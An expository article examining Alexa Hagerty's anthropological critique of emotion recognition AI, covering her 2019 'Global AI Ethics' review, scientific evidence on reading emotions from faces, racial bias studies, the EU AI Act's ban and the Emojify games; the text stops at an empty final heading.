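# Alexa Hagerty's anthropological critique of emotion recognition AI

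## Hagerty's approach to AI and the 2019 review "Global AI Ethics"

Alexa Hagerty is an anthropologist who studies how technologies affect human rights. Much of her work on artificial intelligence concerns emotion recognition technology (ERT), software that infers what a person feels from outward signs, chiefly the face. She disputes the science behind this software and worked on Emojify, a set of online games that let people try it on their own faces. She also argues that people affected by AI systems should have a say in whether and how those systems are used. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019), a broad review of AI's social effects, sets out the view of technology behind these positions.

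Hagerty earned her doctorate at Stanford. According to TechRadar's profile *Alexa Hagerty*, she trained in philosophy and social science and co-founded Dovetail Labs, the research group she and Igor Rubinov belonged to when they wrote the review. At Cambridge, she has held a post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy now lists her as an affiliate. She also gave the Minderoo Centre as her institution in *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, September 2025), which examined how British public services buy sign-language AI. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, calls her an "associate fellow".

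Hagerty did her doctoral fieldwork with forensic teams in Guatemala and Argentina who exhume mass graves and identify victims of state violence, work unrelated to AI. In *A Lovely Grave for Learning*, Hagerty (2018) describes shovelling trenches at a former army camp beside a man whose brother had vanished there, and says the Guatemalan team had identified about 1,600 of some 200,000 dead. In *Message from the Author*, Hagerty (2025) calls exhumation a form of care as well as a source of evidence for trials. But in an interview with the Duke Human Rights Center, she recalled that some of Argentina's Mothers of the Disappeared opposed the earliest exhumations on political rather than scientific grounds, because they feared that a public crime would be reduced to private grief.

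She took the same approach to face recognition. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine used software from the US company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers. In Wired's *In Ukraine, Identifying the Dead Comes at a Human Rights Cost* (2023), Hagerty raised two objections. The first was that the method might not work. She found only one small study with promising results, and quoted the forensic anthropologist Luis Fondebrider, who said the technology lacked scientific credibility. The second, which would hold even if the method worked perfectly, was that a humane use for the dead makes surveillance of the living seem more respectable. Her evidence that Ukraine's humane use served as cover is thin, mainly an interview in which a Ukrainian minister said that most uses would not be public. But the same two questions, whether a technology works and whether anyone should use it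 even if it does, are also central to her writing on ERT.

### How emotion recognition software works

ERT uses some of the same techniques as face recognition, but to estimate what someone feels rather than to identify them. It usually works in three steps. First, a detector scans the image for a face and draws a box around it. Next, the program measures the face. Older systems track fixed points, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and compute how far each has moved. Many then convert these distances into a standard code that assigns a number to each muscle movement, such as a raised cheek or a pulled-up lip corner. Newer systems feed the pixels to a neural network, which learns what to measure during training. Finally, a classifier turns the measurements into a score for each emotion on a fixed list, often happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise,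 plus a neutral option, and reports the one with the highest score. The scores usually add up to one, so a smiling face might get 0.8 for happiness, with the other 0.2 spread over the rest.

To make the training data, developers collect thousands of pictures and either ask actors to pose a named emotion or ask annotators to name the emotion they see. Training then adjusts the program until its output matches these labels. Nobody has to find out what the person in the picture felt, so high accuracy on such a collection means only that the output matches the annotators' judgments or the actors' instructions. The usual list of labels owes much to basic emotion theory, the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that a few innate emotions show in the same expressions everywhere. If that view is wrong, the error is built into the training data.

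### The review's method and terms

The 2019 review "Global AI Ethics", which Microsoft funded, covered much more than AI that analyzes faces. Over nine weeks between December 2018 and February 2019, sixteen researchers, many of them anthropologists, reviewed more than 800 academic articles and monographs in over a dozen languages, along with policy papers, government reports and local media. They covered Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Southern and Eastern Europe, and examined fourteen countries more closely. They wrote a report of 30 to 60 pages on each region or country, and a core team then synthesized the reports.

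Hagerty and Rubinov call their review systematic, but they do not list the fourteen countries or give their search terms or their rules for including a work, so another team could not repeat the search. They disclose the funding in one line after the conclusion. The findings are hardly favorable to the industry, and the only visible trace of the sponsor is that they cite three people with Microsoft posts, none of them critically. Their profession arguably gives them a more direct interest in the conclusions, because their main recommendation is more ethnography. Anthropologists do this research for a living, observing people closely and talking with them in their own setting over a long period.

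Hagerty and Rubinov spend a good part of the article defining three words. One is AI, which they treat as a "technosocial system", meaning that its technical parts cannot be separated from the society that imagines, builds and uses it. Imagination matters because stories shape what engineers attempt and what the public fears. Americans grew up with the *Terminator* films and many Japanese with the friendly robot Astro Boy. Hagerty and Rubinov add that most Japanese families still prefer human carers for their elderly, so the stories are a poor guide to behaviour. Design raises the questions of who takes part and whose lives become data. They cite an estimate that an average US household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generates none. When it comes to use, even a well-made system enters a place that already has its own laws and inequalities.

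"Global AI Ethics" defines culture as shared understandings that keep changing and are inseparable from a society's past, politics and economy. It criticizes what the anthropologist and physician Arthur Kleinman called the "trait list", the habit of explaining people by a set of fixed beliefs that their nation or ethnic group supposedly holds. In one example, a Mexican immigrant with HIV kept missing clinic appointments for his HIV-positive son, and his doctor in California asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs stood in the way. The anthropologist found that the man drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

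Hagerty and Rubinov do not always keep to their own rule. They write that someone who grew up in China is more likely to see privacy as a matter for the family than for the individual, and that surveillance seems to stir little controversy in China or Singapore. They hedge both statements and then report growing unease in the two countries, but the statements still read like a list of cultural traits.

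"Global AI Ethics" treats ethics, too, as a living system. It includes formal doctrines, such as Kant's or Confucius's, together with law, custom, common sense and personal experience, so nobody can study it apart from culture. But if ethics and culture are inseparable, an outsider needs some ground for calling a local practice harmful. The review denies that all systems of values are equal and appeals to "human flourishing", which it never defines. The question stayed open for Hagerty. She sat on *Global implications* (Malliaraki, Poulson and colleagues, 2019), a panel at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that discussed whether any claims about the implications of AI apply everywhere.

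"Global AI Ethics" presents three findings. First, AI's effects, and people's understanding of it, will differ markedly from region to region. Second, AI can deepen social inequality, and low- and middle-income countries may be more exposed to its harms and benefit less from it. Third, the on-the-ground research needed to settle the details has not been done.

### Two cases, and their sources

Facebook translates its "like" button into Brazilian Portuguese as *curtir*, an acceptable translation that is closer in meaning to "enjoy". In the western state of Mato Grosso do Sul, the Guarani and Kaiowá peoples were trying to recover land from agribusiness, and their assembly, Aty Guasu, posted videos of militia shootings and photographs of murdered activists' funerals. According to Hagerty and Rubinov, many users found the posts important but were reluctant to "enjoy" them. Facebook's ranking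 program treated the lack of likes as a sign that the political movement's posts were unpopular and showed them to fewer people.

The case comes from Ochigame and Holston (2016), *Filtering Dissent*, which gives a more detailed and more tentative account. Rodrigo Ochigame did the fieldwork in May and June 2014. He and James Holston blame four filters. The state's agribusiness federation, Famasul, paid Facebook to promote its posts. The ranking favoured popular posts, posts similar to those a user had already liked, and posts from friends, which kept indigenous and non-indigenous users apart because few were friends with each other. The wording of the button matters mainly for the popularity filter. Hagerty and Rubinov present as a finding what Ochigame and Holston only inferred about why users held back. *Filtering Dissent* offers no interviews on this point and only asks, rhetorically, how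 many people will "enjoy" scenes of violence.

The numbers are also a problem, because Ochigame and Holston worked from public counts of likes and shares and had no direct figures for how many people saw each post. Aty Guasu averaged 0.9 likes per post and Famasul 9.3, but 49,194 people had liked Famasul's page and only 5,154 had liked Aty Guasu's. Per thousand page followers, the gap almost closes, with about 0.17 likes per post for Aty Guasu and 0.19 for Famasul. A Catholic missionary organisation that documents killings of indigenous people, and whose Brazilian readers used the same button, received nearly 1. These figures are rough, since followings grow over time and poor reach may itself have kept Aty Guasu's small, but they make it hard to attribute much of the difference to the verb "like".

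Of the people Ochigame informally questioned in the state capital, only non-indigenous activists had seen anything by indigenous activists on social media. This is better evidence that the posts did not spread widely, though it remains unclear which filter stopped them.

When Hagerty and Rubinov wrote, Saudi law barred women from travelling abroad without the consent of a male guardian, which guardians had once given on a signed "yellow slip". They describe an app that replaced the slip and sent guardians text messages about women's movements. In their reading, the technology enforced the existing order because it was introduced into that order, not necessarily because it was biased or flawed. Some women used other technology to resist. The activist Manal al-Sharif alerted her Twitter followers whenever her husband received a text about her.

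"Global AI Ethics" sources this account loosely, citing a 2015 ethnographic study, whose title gives its subject as Filipino migrants in Saudi Arabia, and a 2012 newspaper report on the text alerts. PBS, the US broadcaster, and Human Rights Watch give better accounts of the government platform, Absher. PBS explained that Absher replaced the paper permit and carried out existing law, so removing it would have left guardianship in place. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that with online approval, guardians could no longer use the tiresome trip to the ministry as an excuse. It also documented at least three women who fled the country after getting a father's phone password and changing the travel permission themselves.

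In August 2019, about a month after the review, the authorities began to enforce new rules that let women travel without a guardian's permission. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that nobody had yet updated Absher to match, and that women who had campaigned for the reform were still in prison or on trial. Guardianship continued in other areas of life, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) describes a personal status law that formally enshrines it and requires a woman to have her guardian's permission to marry. The episode fits Hagerty and Rubinov's reading rather well, since the platform stayed the same while the rule that gave it power over travellers ended. However, the episode involves no AI, because Absher recorded a permission and sent a text.

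### What the proxies can support

"Global AI Ethics" found little systematic research on AI's social effects anywhere in the world, so it used older technologies such as mobile phones, social media and CCTV as proxies. It treats their effects as "leading indicators" of what AI will do.

This is enough to support the claim that effects vary by region, which requires only that local laws and habits shape the tools people use. Decades of research on other technologies support that premise, and it would be odd if AI were the exception. But the claim is modest and doesn't help predict which countries will suffer which harms.

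The claim about inequality is harder to support. "Global AI Ethics" states in its abstract that the pattern known from the United States "exists on a global scale", but concedes of face recognition for Brazilian police that "we can only speculate". Its American evidence concerns AI itself, such as biased recruiting tools and credit algorithms. Much of the rest consists of forecasts, such as the consultancy PwC's estimate that China and the United States will collect 70 per cent of the wealth AI generates by 2030, and cases about social media, state surveillance and identity cards. India's biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, is one of the cases closest to direct evidence. Critics linked its failures to lost food rations and several deaths by starvation. With 92 per cent of some 1.34 billion people enrolled, an error rate of 2 per cent would affect almost 25 million of them.

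Such cases show that automated systems can hurt poor people in poor countries, but not how often, because Hagerty and Rubinov never count how many of their 800 works reported harm and how many reported benefit. A different choice of proxy would also have given a more favorable picture, since mobile phones brought payments to millions of Kenyans without bank accounts. The evidence supports little more than the heading Hagerty and Rubinov gave this finding, that AI "can exacerbate social inequality".

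Hagerty and Rubinov's finding that research is missing rests directly on their search, not on proxies, so it is only as reliable as a nine-week search. The article's strongest argument for fieldwork is a case in which close study made a technology look less threatening. Drawing on specialists in China's social credit system, they reported that it was a patchwork of local pilots, with no unified national score and no use of face recognition in its data. Foreign news reports had described it as a score for every citizen, fed by face-recognition cameras.

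Anthropologists have since paid AI more attention. Cearns (2026) wrote the entry *Artificial intelligence* for the *Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology*, and the University of Oxford's *Intelligent artifice?* (2026) is part of a term of anthropology seminars on AI's "uneven grounds". This interest does not show that the 2019 gap in field studies has closed, least of all in the poorer countries where Hagerty and Rubinov thought it mattered most. Unequal treatment also occurs within richer countries. *BSL is not for sale* describes British public services buying sign-language AI without adequately involving the Deaf people who will depend on it.

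The 2019 article already mentioned emotion recognition briefly. Hagerty and Rubinov list AI projects from around the world, including soil analysis in Nigeria and an app that warns commuters in Rio of shootings. The list also includes an Indian start-up whose algorithm reads pupils' faces to gauge whether they have understood the lesson, and a private company whose cameras in the São Paulo subway sort passengers' reactions to advertisements into "happy, unsatisfied, surprised, or neutral". Hagerty and Rubinov ask what social effects these projects will have, but not whether the systems can correctly identify what people feel. Their proxies could not have helped answer that second question, because mobile phones and ordinary CCTV cameras don't infer emotions.

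## The argument against reading emotions from faces

Hagerty turned to emotion recognition technology in 2021, when she and Alexandra Albert, a social scientist who works on citizen science, argued against it in an article for The Conversation. They wrote that the software measures facial movements and assumes that they show feeling, and that this assumption is unsound. They also argued that the systems are racially biased, and that even one that read everyone accurately would be a form of intimate surveillance, which people may not want. Better engineering or better evidence could in principle overturn the first three claims, but not the last.

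### Basic emotion theory and its critics

Hagerty and Albert trace most ERT to basic emotion theory. In the 1960s Paul Ekman travelled to the highlands of Papua New Guinea to work with the Fore, who had little contact with Westerners or mass media. As Kate Crawford describes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, he showed people cards with facial expressions and checked whether they described the emotions as he did. He took their answers as support for his view that basic emotions look the same everywhere. The theory also allows for culturally learned "display rules", such as hiding anger from a superior. These rules make the theory harder to refute, but they don't help the software, which can analyze only the expression a person shows.

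Hagerty and Albert write that anthropology shows that people express emotions differently across cultures, but they don't name a study. Among the best known is Catherine Lutz's *Unnatural Emotions* (1988). Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll, and found that its emotion words did not match English ones. *Fago* combines compassion, love and sadness. *Song* is anger that the speaker considers justified because someone has broken a shared rule, so using the word is partly a moral judgment. Her work challenges the fixed list of labels that ERT uses, but it is weaker evidence about faces because she studied how people talked and lived together rather than how their facial muscles moved.

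Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed pictures of faces to people in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea. Westerners usually describe a wide-eyed, gasping face as fearful, but the islanders saw it as angry and threatening, according to the philosophers Dale and Gubka in *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice*. Display rules cannot easily explain this result, because they govern which expressions people show, not how they interpret a face in a picture.

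Judging pictures of facial expressions is different from making them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the review Hagerty and Albert rely on most, found no published study that had measured how people in remote, small-scale societies move their faces during emotional events. Ekman photographed the Fore in their daily lives, but he inferred the emotion in each picture from what he knew of the situation. As of 2019, then, nobody had run the strongest test of universal expressions, and the anthropological evidence was less conclusive than Hagerty and Albert's wording implies.

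### How much a scowl reveals

Barrett and colleagues had much more evidence from the United States and other developed countries than from elsewhere. They asked how reliably the expected facial expression appears when someone feels an emotion, and how specific it is, meaning how rarely it appears without that emotion. Inferring an emotion from a face requires both reliability and specificity.

On reliability, they cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. People made the expected face in an average of 19 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The meta-analysis gave no overall figure for specificity because most studies didn't report how often the expected face appeared without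 the emotion. Researchers long took the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a mark of real joy. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Whether the fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose a worker is angry in 5 per cent of moments, and scowls in 30 per cent of the angry moments and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 moments, the worker is angry 50 times and scowls in 15 of them. In the other 950 moments the worker scowls 95 times, perhaps from concentration or bright light. Only 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14 per cent, come from anger, so a program that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about six times out of seven. A scowl still nearly triples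 the probability of anger, but that probability also depends on the setting. In a quarrel where the worker is angry half the time, a scowl would indicate anger 75 per cent of the time.

The 30 per cent figure may be too high. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett put the real figure for scowling in anger at about 25 per cent.

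Barrett and colleagues do accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than by chance. Hagerty and Albert report the Barrett group's conclusion fairly, as a finding that nobody can "readily" infer feelings from faces. Hagerty went further than the evidence supports in an interview from the same year, the Goethe-Institut's *We Cannot Begin to Talk About Benefits*, which describes Ekman's theory as challenged, "if not outright debunked".

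Emotion is also hard to measure. To test whether a face shows anger, a researcher must first know that the person is angry, and Barrett and colleagues point out that every way of establishing this relies on someone's judgment, often the participant's own. Poor measures usually weaken correlations, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.32. But this does little to help the companies that sell ERT, which face the same difficulty when they try to show that their products detect feelings.

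Training on posed expressions may make emotion recognition systems less reliable, because people who pose an emotion come closer to the expected face than people who feel one. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) sampled two leading image collections that supposedly show natural expressions. They judged 46.5 per cent of the sampled images from one and 35.3 per cent from the other to be posed. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to rely partly on clues such as studio lighting and plain backgrounds.

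Khan and Stinson suggest that developers could stop claiming that expressions reveal inner states and instead treat them as social signals, which people send on purpose. Hagerty and Albert's objection to the underlying theory would then no longer apply. But such a product would be of little use to a border guard who wants to know which travellers are secretly afraid.

### Whether context solves the problem

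The best evidence for shared expressions comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google. It used a neural network to identify which expressions go with which situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions. The study covered about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 facial expressions most commonly shared around the world*. Each kind of expression was associated with a distinct set of contexts, and these associations were 70 per cent preserved across twelve world regions.

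This vast amount of material from everyday life is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its expressions from scratch. But it doesn't reveal what anyone in the videos felt, because Cowen and colleagues linked faces to contexts, and a bored guest at a wedding also smiles. The 70 per cent figure describes how closely the regions resemble one another, not how often a face reveals the right emotion.

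Dale and Gubka reply to the critics that if expressions vary with context, a program that considers both should do better than one that sees only the face. They accept that current systems have serious accuracy problems, but expect future ones to consider gestures, how people treat those around them, and even the temperature of the room. Engineers have largely come to agree with the critics about the face on its own. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of the field, acknowledges that the face alone may not be enough, because the same movement can mean different things depending on speech, scene and culture. *LG-GER* (2026), which deals with group emotions, notes that the surroundings can be more informative than the face.

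Models improve when they combine cues from the face and the situation. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a small GPT-4o model to estimate from both how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings were. The correlation between its estimates and the reference values rose from 0.58 to 0.68 when the researchers had the model adjust the weight it gave to the face.

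Models did less well on a harder test. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed seven multimodal models short videos and had them choose among seven emotions. With picture and sound intact, the best model matched the label 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. Voice partly compensated for degraded facial detail. On clips with such degradation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash matched the label 51 per cent of the time with sound and 38 per cent without it. The study did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well score higher.

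Even a much higher score would only show agreement with annotators, often about acted emotions, because several of the collections behind this test draw on films and television. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how far such outside judgments are from what people report feeling, though they used voices and words instead of faces. They trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on other speakers, who had rated their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Most models reached about 0.3 for how positive or negative the speakers felt.

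The exception was speech about matters of great personal importance, where agreement on positive and negative feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A language model had judged which passages were important, with only a light human check. The objection about missing context therefore holds against software that analyzes only faces, but it is weakening against systems that also analyze speech and setting. Those systems may read feelings fairly well when people talk about what matters most to them, which is also when they might most want privacy. But even with more context, an observer's label is not a record of what someone felt.

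### The evidence of racial bias

Hagerty and Albert cite only one study as evidence that ERT itself is racially biased. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, compared how two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored photographs of Black and white professional basketball players. Rhue explained in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that the study used 400 official portraits from the 2016–17 season. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program scored them as three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave two players almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated the Black player 27 per cent angry and the white player 0.13 per cent.

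Hagerty and Albert write that the systems rate Black faces as angrier whatever the expression. This is true of Face++, but Microsoft's program mainly rated Black faces as more contemptuous, and that gap appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened. They also acknowledge that "the study of racial bias in ERT is small", which could refer to Rhue's study or the whole field; both were small. Rhue tested two products on one kind of portrait of one group of athletes. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion feature.

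Newer tests mostly find bias too, but in less uniform patterns. Khan and Stinson ran two models on a large collection of faces and checked a sample of the results by eye. Among the faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion, 23.4 per cent of the white people were smiling, compared with 33 per cent of the Black people and 37.7 per cent of the Southeast Asian people. For Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the difference from white faces was not statistically significant. This measure can mislead, because a group that smiled more in its photographs would tend to have more smiles among its errors even if the model were unbiased. But neutral faces showed a similar pattern, at 32.7 per cent for white people and 51.2 per cent for Black people.

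General-purpose models also have this problem. In *From Bias to Balance*, Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues (2024) tested four, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and found that anger was mistaken for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in white women. However, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of a huge collection of web images, found only "subtle and model-dependent" links between race and emotion, and stronger ones between gender and emotion. Accuracy also varied with age in a test of four commercial systems cited by Dale and Gubka. It was often above 85 per cent for younger and middle-aged adults, but no system averaged above 68 per cent for older adults.

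Analysing words as well as faces may introduce another kind of bias. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested text-based emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. For those tweets, they used the judgments of African American speakers of the dialect as the standard. One popular model wrongly labelled 60 per cent of the non-angry tweets in the dialect as angry, compared with 25 per cent of those in general American English. The gap is large, though only three people set the standard for the dialect and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

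The claim that ERT makes different errors for different groups has better support now than it did in 2021. The narrower claim, that these systems rate Black faces as angrier whatever the expression, still rests mainly on Rhue's results for a single product. Developers may be able to reduce bias with more varied training data, as Dale and Gubka expect.

### The case against an accurate system

Hagerty and Albert borrow a point from the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who said that face recognition can hurt people both when it fails and when it works, since even a perfect system can easily be used as a weapon against a community. Hagerty later objected to face recognition of the war dead in Ukraine on similar grounds. By the same reasoning, accuracy adds to the harm of emotion recognition. People control much of what they show, and an employee may hide irritation from a manager or fear from a bully.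 The better a system detects these hidden emotions, the more its owner learns that the person meant to keep private.

Emotion recognition can be criticized both for failing to detect feelings and for spying on them, because the two objections apply in different cases. When a system is wrong, people suffer for emotions they never had, and when it is right, they lose control over who knows what they feel. A system that is right about half the time would cause both harms.

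Hagerty and Albert only ask whether people want such surveillance, and leave the argument against it largely unstated. Philosophers have since made that argument. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, defends the social value of emotional expressions and argues that even an ideal system would put it at risk. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) warns that people could become alienated from their own emotions, and that a dominant group could impose its emotional norms on a marginalized group and treat that group's own norms as deviant. Randi Williams of the Algorithmic Justice League, quoted in AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, sees a high risk that companies or politicians will use such systems to manipulate people.

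Dale and Gubka's own objection applies even when the software reads an emotion correctly. For example, an interviewer makes a disparaging remark about a job applicant's race or gender, and the applicant feels angry. The software reports the anger accurately, and the interviewer, who thinks angry people make poor colleagues, rejects the applicant. The software does not detect whether the anger was apt. In Dale and Gubka's account, anger is apt only if its object is offensive and the person has good evidence of that. They call judging an apt emotion inapt "affective indiscrimination", and consider it an injustice even when it has no further consequences, because it denies people respect for having responded correctly to the world.

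Human interviewers make the same mistake. Dale and Gubka reply that a numerical score makes the judgment look objective, and that it becomes unclear whether the interviewer, the employer or the developer is responsible. Another objection is that anger is useful information whether or not it is warranted, since angry people may be hard to work with. They answer that anger doesn't determine what a person will do, and that this applicant might simply file a complaint.

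Dale and Gubka's argument works well for hiring, but it supports less than Hagerty wants. They do not consider ERT inherently unjust, and they see its inaccuracy as a reason to improve it rather than stop research. Their point about aptness also depends partly on the software's present limits. A model given the whole interview could detect the insult. People would then have to decide whether a machine should judge which emotions are justified, which is arguably more intrusive than detecting them.

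### Hagerty's remedy and the EU AI Act

In the Goethe-Institut interview, Hagerty called for scientific review of ERT, "robust human rights assessments" and regulation. She also wanted to ban some uses, and "possibly all uses", because she considered them incompatible with human rights. Her doubts about the science cannot justify a total ban without the surveillance argument, since a system might one day pass the review.

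The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble gives the same two kinds of reason as Hagerty. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified, and also mentions the intrusiveness of these systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The exceptions fit the concerns about intrusiveness and power better than the scientific ones, because inferring fear from a face is no more reliable when the purpose is safety.

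The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities enforce it, and since August 2025 companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, extend the ban to job applicants, so it covers the interview that opens Hagerty and Albert's article. But the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban doesn't cover programs that analyze only written text, like the ones Dorn and colleagues tested.

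Most of the other uses that worry Hagerty and Albert remain legal under the Act, including border control, policing and tests of customers' reactions. The Act classes these uses as high-risk and requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system, which is similar to the human rights assessment Hagerty asked for. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban in place. The Act is therefore more permissive at borders than in workplaces and schools, even though travellers have less power to refuse than employees or students.

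## Emojify: the games and their results

In The Conversation, Hagerty and Albert argued against ERT and then invited readers to try it on the Emojify website, which they had helped to build. They described the site as a citizen science project, in which members of the public contribute to research, and asked visitors for their views on the technology.

### From laboratories to a website

The original plan was more ambitious. In September 2019 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and three partners set up a £500,000 fund for experiments in "collective intelligence", which means groups of people pooling what they know, often with the help of machines. Dovetail Labs received one of the fifteen grants, each worth up to £31,250, for a set of "citizen science labs". Nesta said participants would do activities that made them question the assumptions behind ERT, and would produce measurements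 and quick ethnographic observations to test whether emotions are universal. Dovetail wanted to find out whether taking part changes people's minds about the technology and the research behind it.

By October 2021, when the foundation published its results in Nesta's *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0*, the question had become whether games could "engage the public" in the debate. That is much easier to answer, since a game can engage people without changing their minds. The public's role had also shrunk, because players contributed opinions rather than data about emotion. This makes Emojify closer to a survey than to the research Dovetail had planned.

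The pandemic probably played a part, since it forced many other grantees to move workshops online or cancel them. Nesta also put Dovetail in touch with Albert, then at University College London (UCL), and they settled on a website with "serious games", which are meant to inform as well as entertain. Albert recalled that people were exhausted, so the team had to convey a lot of information and still keep it fun. Hagerty told Tech Monitor that they wanted something quick and amusing with a wide reach.

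The site opened at the start of April 2021. Hagerty led the project and Igor Rubinov directed the design, according to LBC's *Scientists create online game to show risks of AI emotion recognition* (2021). The researchers promised that the site would not collect or save images or any data from the emotion system. They kept only the answers to some optional questions, such as whether visitors had come across the technology before and whether they found it useful or worrying. Visitors still had to turn on their webcams to begin, although the site warned about face scanning. TNW's *Can AI read your emotions?* (2021) included its reporter's own results for readers who were reluctant to do so.

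### Fake Smile

In the first game, Fake Smile, the player makes faces at the webcam to show happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger. The program labels each face with an emotion, and the player tries to get all six labels in quick succession. Hagerty explained in The Verge's *Discover the stupidity of AI emotion recognition with this little browser game* that players make six expressions in a row without feeling the six emotions. When the program labels a forced grin as happiness, they know from their own experience that the label is wrong.

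Reporters who played had mixed results. Walsh, in *The perils of AI emotion recognition*, found the program easy to fool with a fake smile. The Verge's reporter found that it often labelled even exaggerated expressions "neutral", and it called TNW's reporter sad when he was not making a sad face. The program recognized the fake smile but was wrong about the feeling, whereas in the other cases it failed to recognize the expression. A program that was better at recognizing expressions would make fewer mistakes like the last two, but fake smiles would fool it more reliably.

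The game therefore could not have come out in the software's favour, because a program that recognized a posed face had been fooled and one that didn't was inaccurate. This is fair enough for a demonstration, and a single fake smile refutes the assumption Hagerty described to the press at the launch, that faces "perfectly mirror" feelings. But she put it more carefully to The Verge, saying that the technology assumes a very predictable correlation between the two, which even 40,000 fake smiles cannot refute.

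Fake Smile also doesn't measure how accurate the software is when people are not posing. Everyone who plays is posing, so the game would not distinguish a program that was right about 95 per cent of spontaneous smiles from one that was right about half of them. To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare the program's labels with what people say they feel in ordinary life. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, cite a workplace study that did this and found that the two agreed less than 60 per cent of the time.

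The game is more relevant to situations where people have good reason to pose. Job applicants smile at recruiters and waiters smile at rude customers, whatever they feel. An employer who scans those faces will get much the same result as the game.

People are fooled by fake smiles too. Hagerty answered in The Verge that people who misread each other have many ways to correct the mistake, but lose them when the reading is automatic or secret. This is a sensible point about how organizations use the software, but Fake Smile doesn't illustrate it, because players see every label immediately and can try again.

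### Wink/Blink

In the second game, the player decides whether a person in a picture is winking or blinking. A short paragraph beside the picture describes the situation, which gives the player the context needed to answer. The game ends with a note that emotion recognition software in everyday use has no such paragraph. Players who answer correctly see a message that congratulates them on reading faces in context, says these systems cannot do so, and welcomes them to the "emojification resistance".

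In a 1968 lecture, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a very similar example, now familiar to philosophers and anthropologists. He imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at an accomplice. A third boy then parodies the second boy's clumsy wink, and might first practise the parody alone. The eyelid moves in the same way whether the boy is twitching, conspiring, mocking or rehearsing. Ryle called a report of only the movement a "thin" description, and a report that includes what the boy is trying to do a "thick" one.

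The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the example famous in his 1973 essay "Thick Description", which argued that ethnographers should aim for thick descriptions. Geertz remarked that someone who observed only the movements, as a camera does, could not tell the twitch from the wink. Software that analyzes only faces has the same limitation. When Hagerty described the game to The Verge, she similarly distinguished an involuntary action from a meaningful gesture. But she did not mention Ryle or Geertz, so it is only a guess that the game comes from them.

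A blink normally closes both eyes and a wink only one, so a program could often tell them apart by the eyelids alone. Ryle's version is stricter because he had both boys close the same eye, so that the movement alone could not distinguish a wink from a blink.

The contest between player and machine is also uneven because only the player gets the paragraph. Without it, a person would often have to guess too. Wink/Blink shows that context matters and that a program limited to faces lacks it, but not that machines can't use context. A model that takes both text and pictures could be given the same paragraph, and such models do improve when they have cues from the situation. Still, a person who already understood the scene had to write that paragraph. Nobody writes one for each passenger in a subway station, so a system there would have to infer the context itself.

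### What the visitors' answers show

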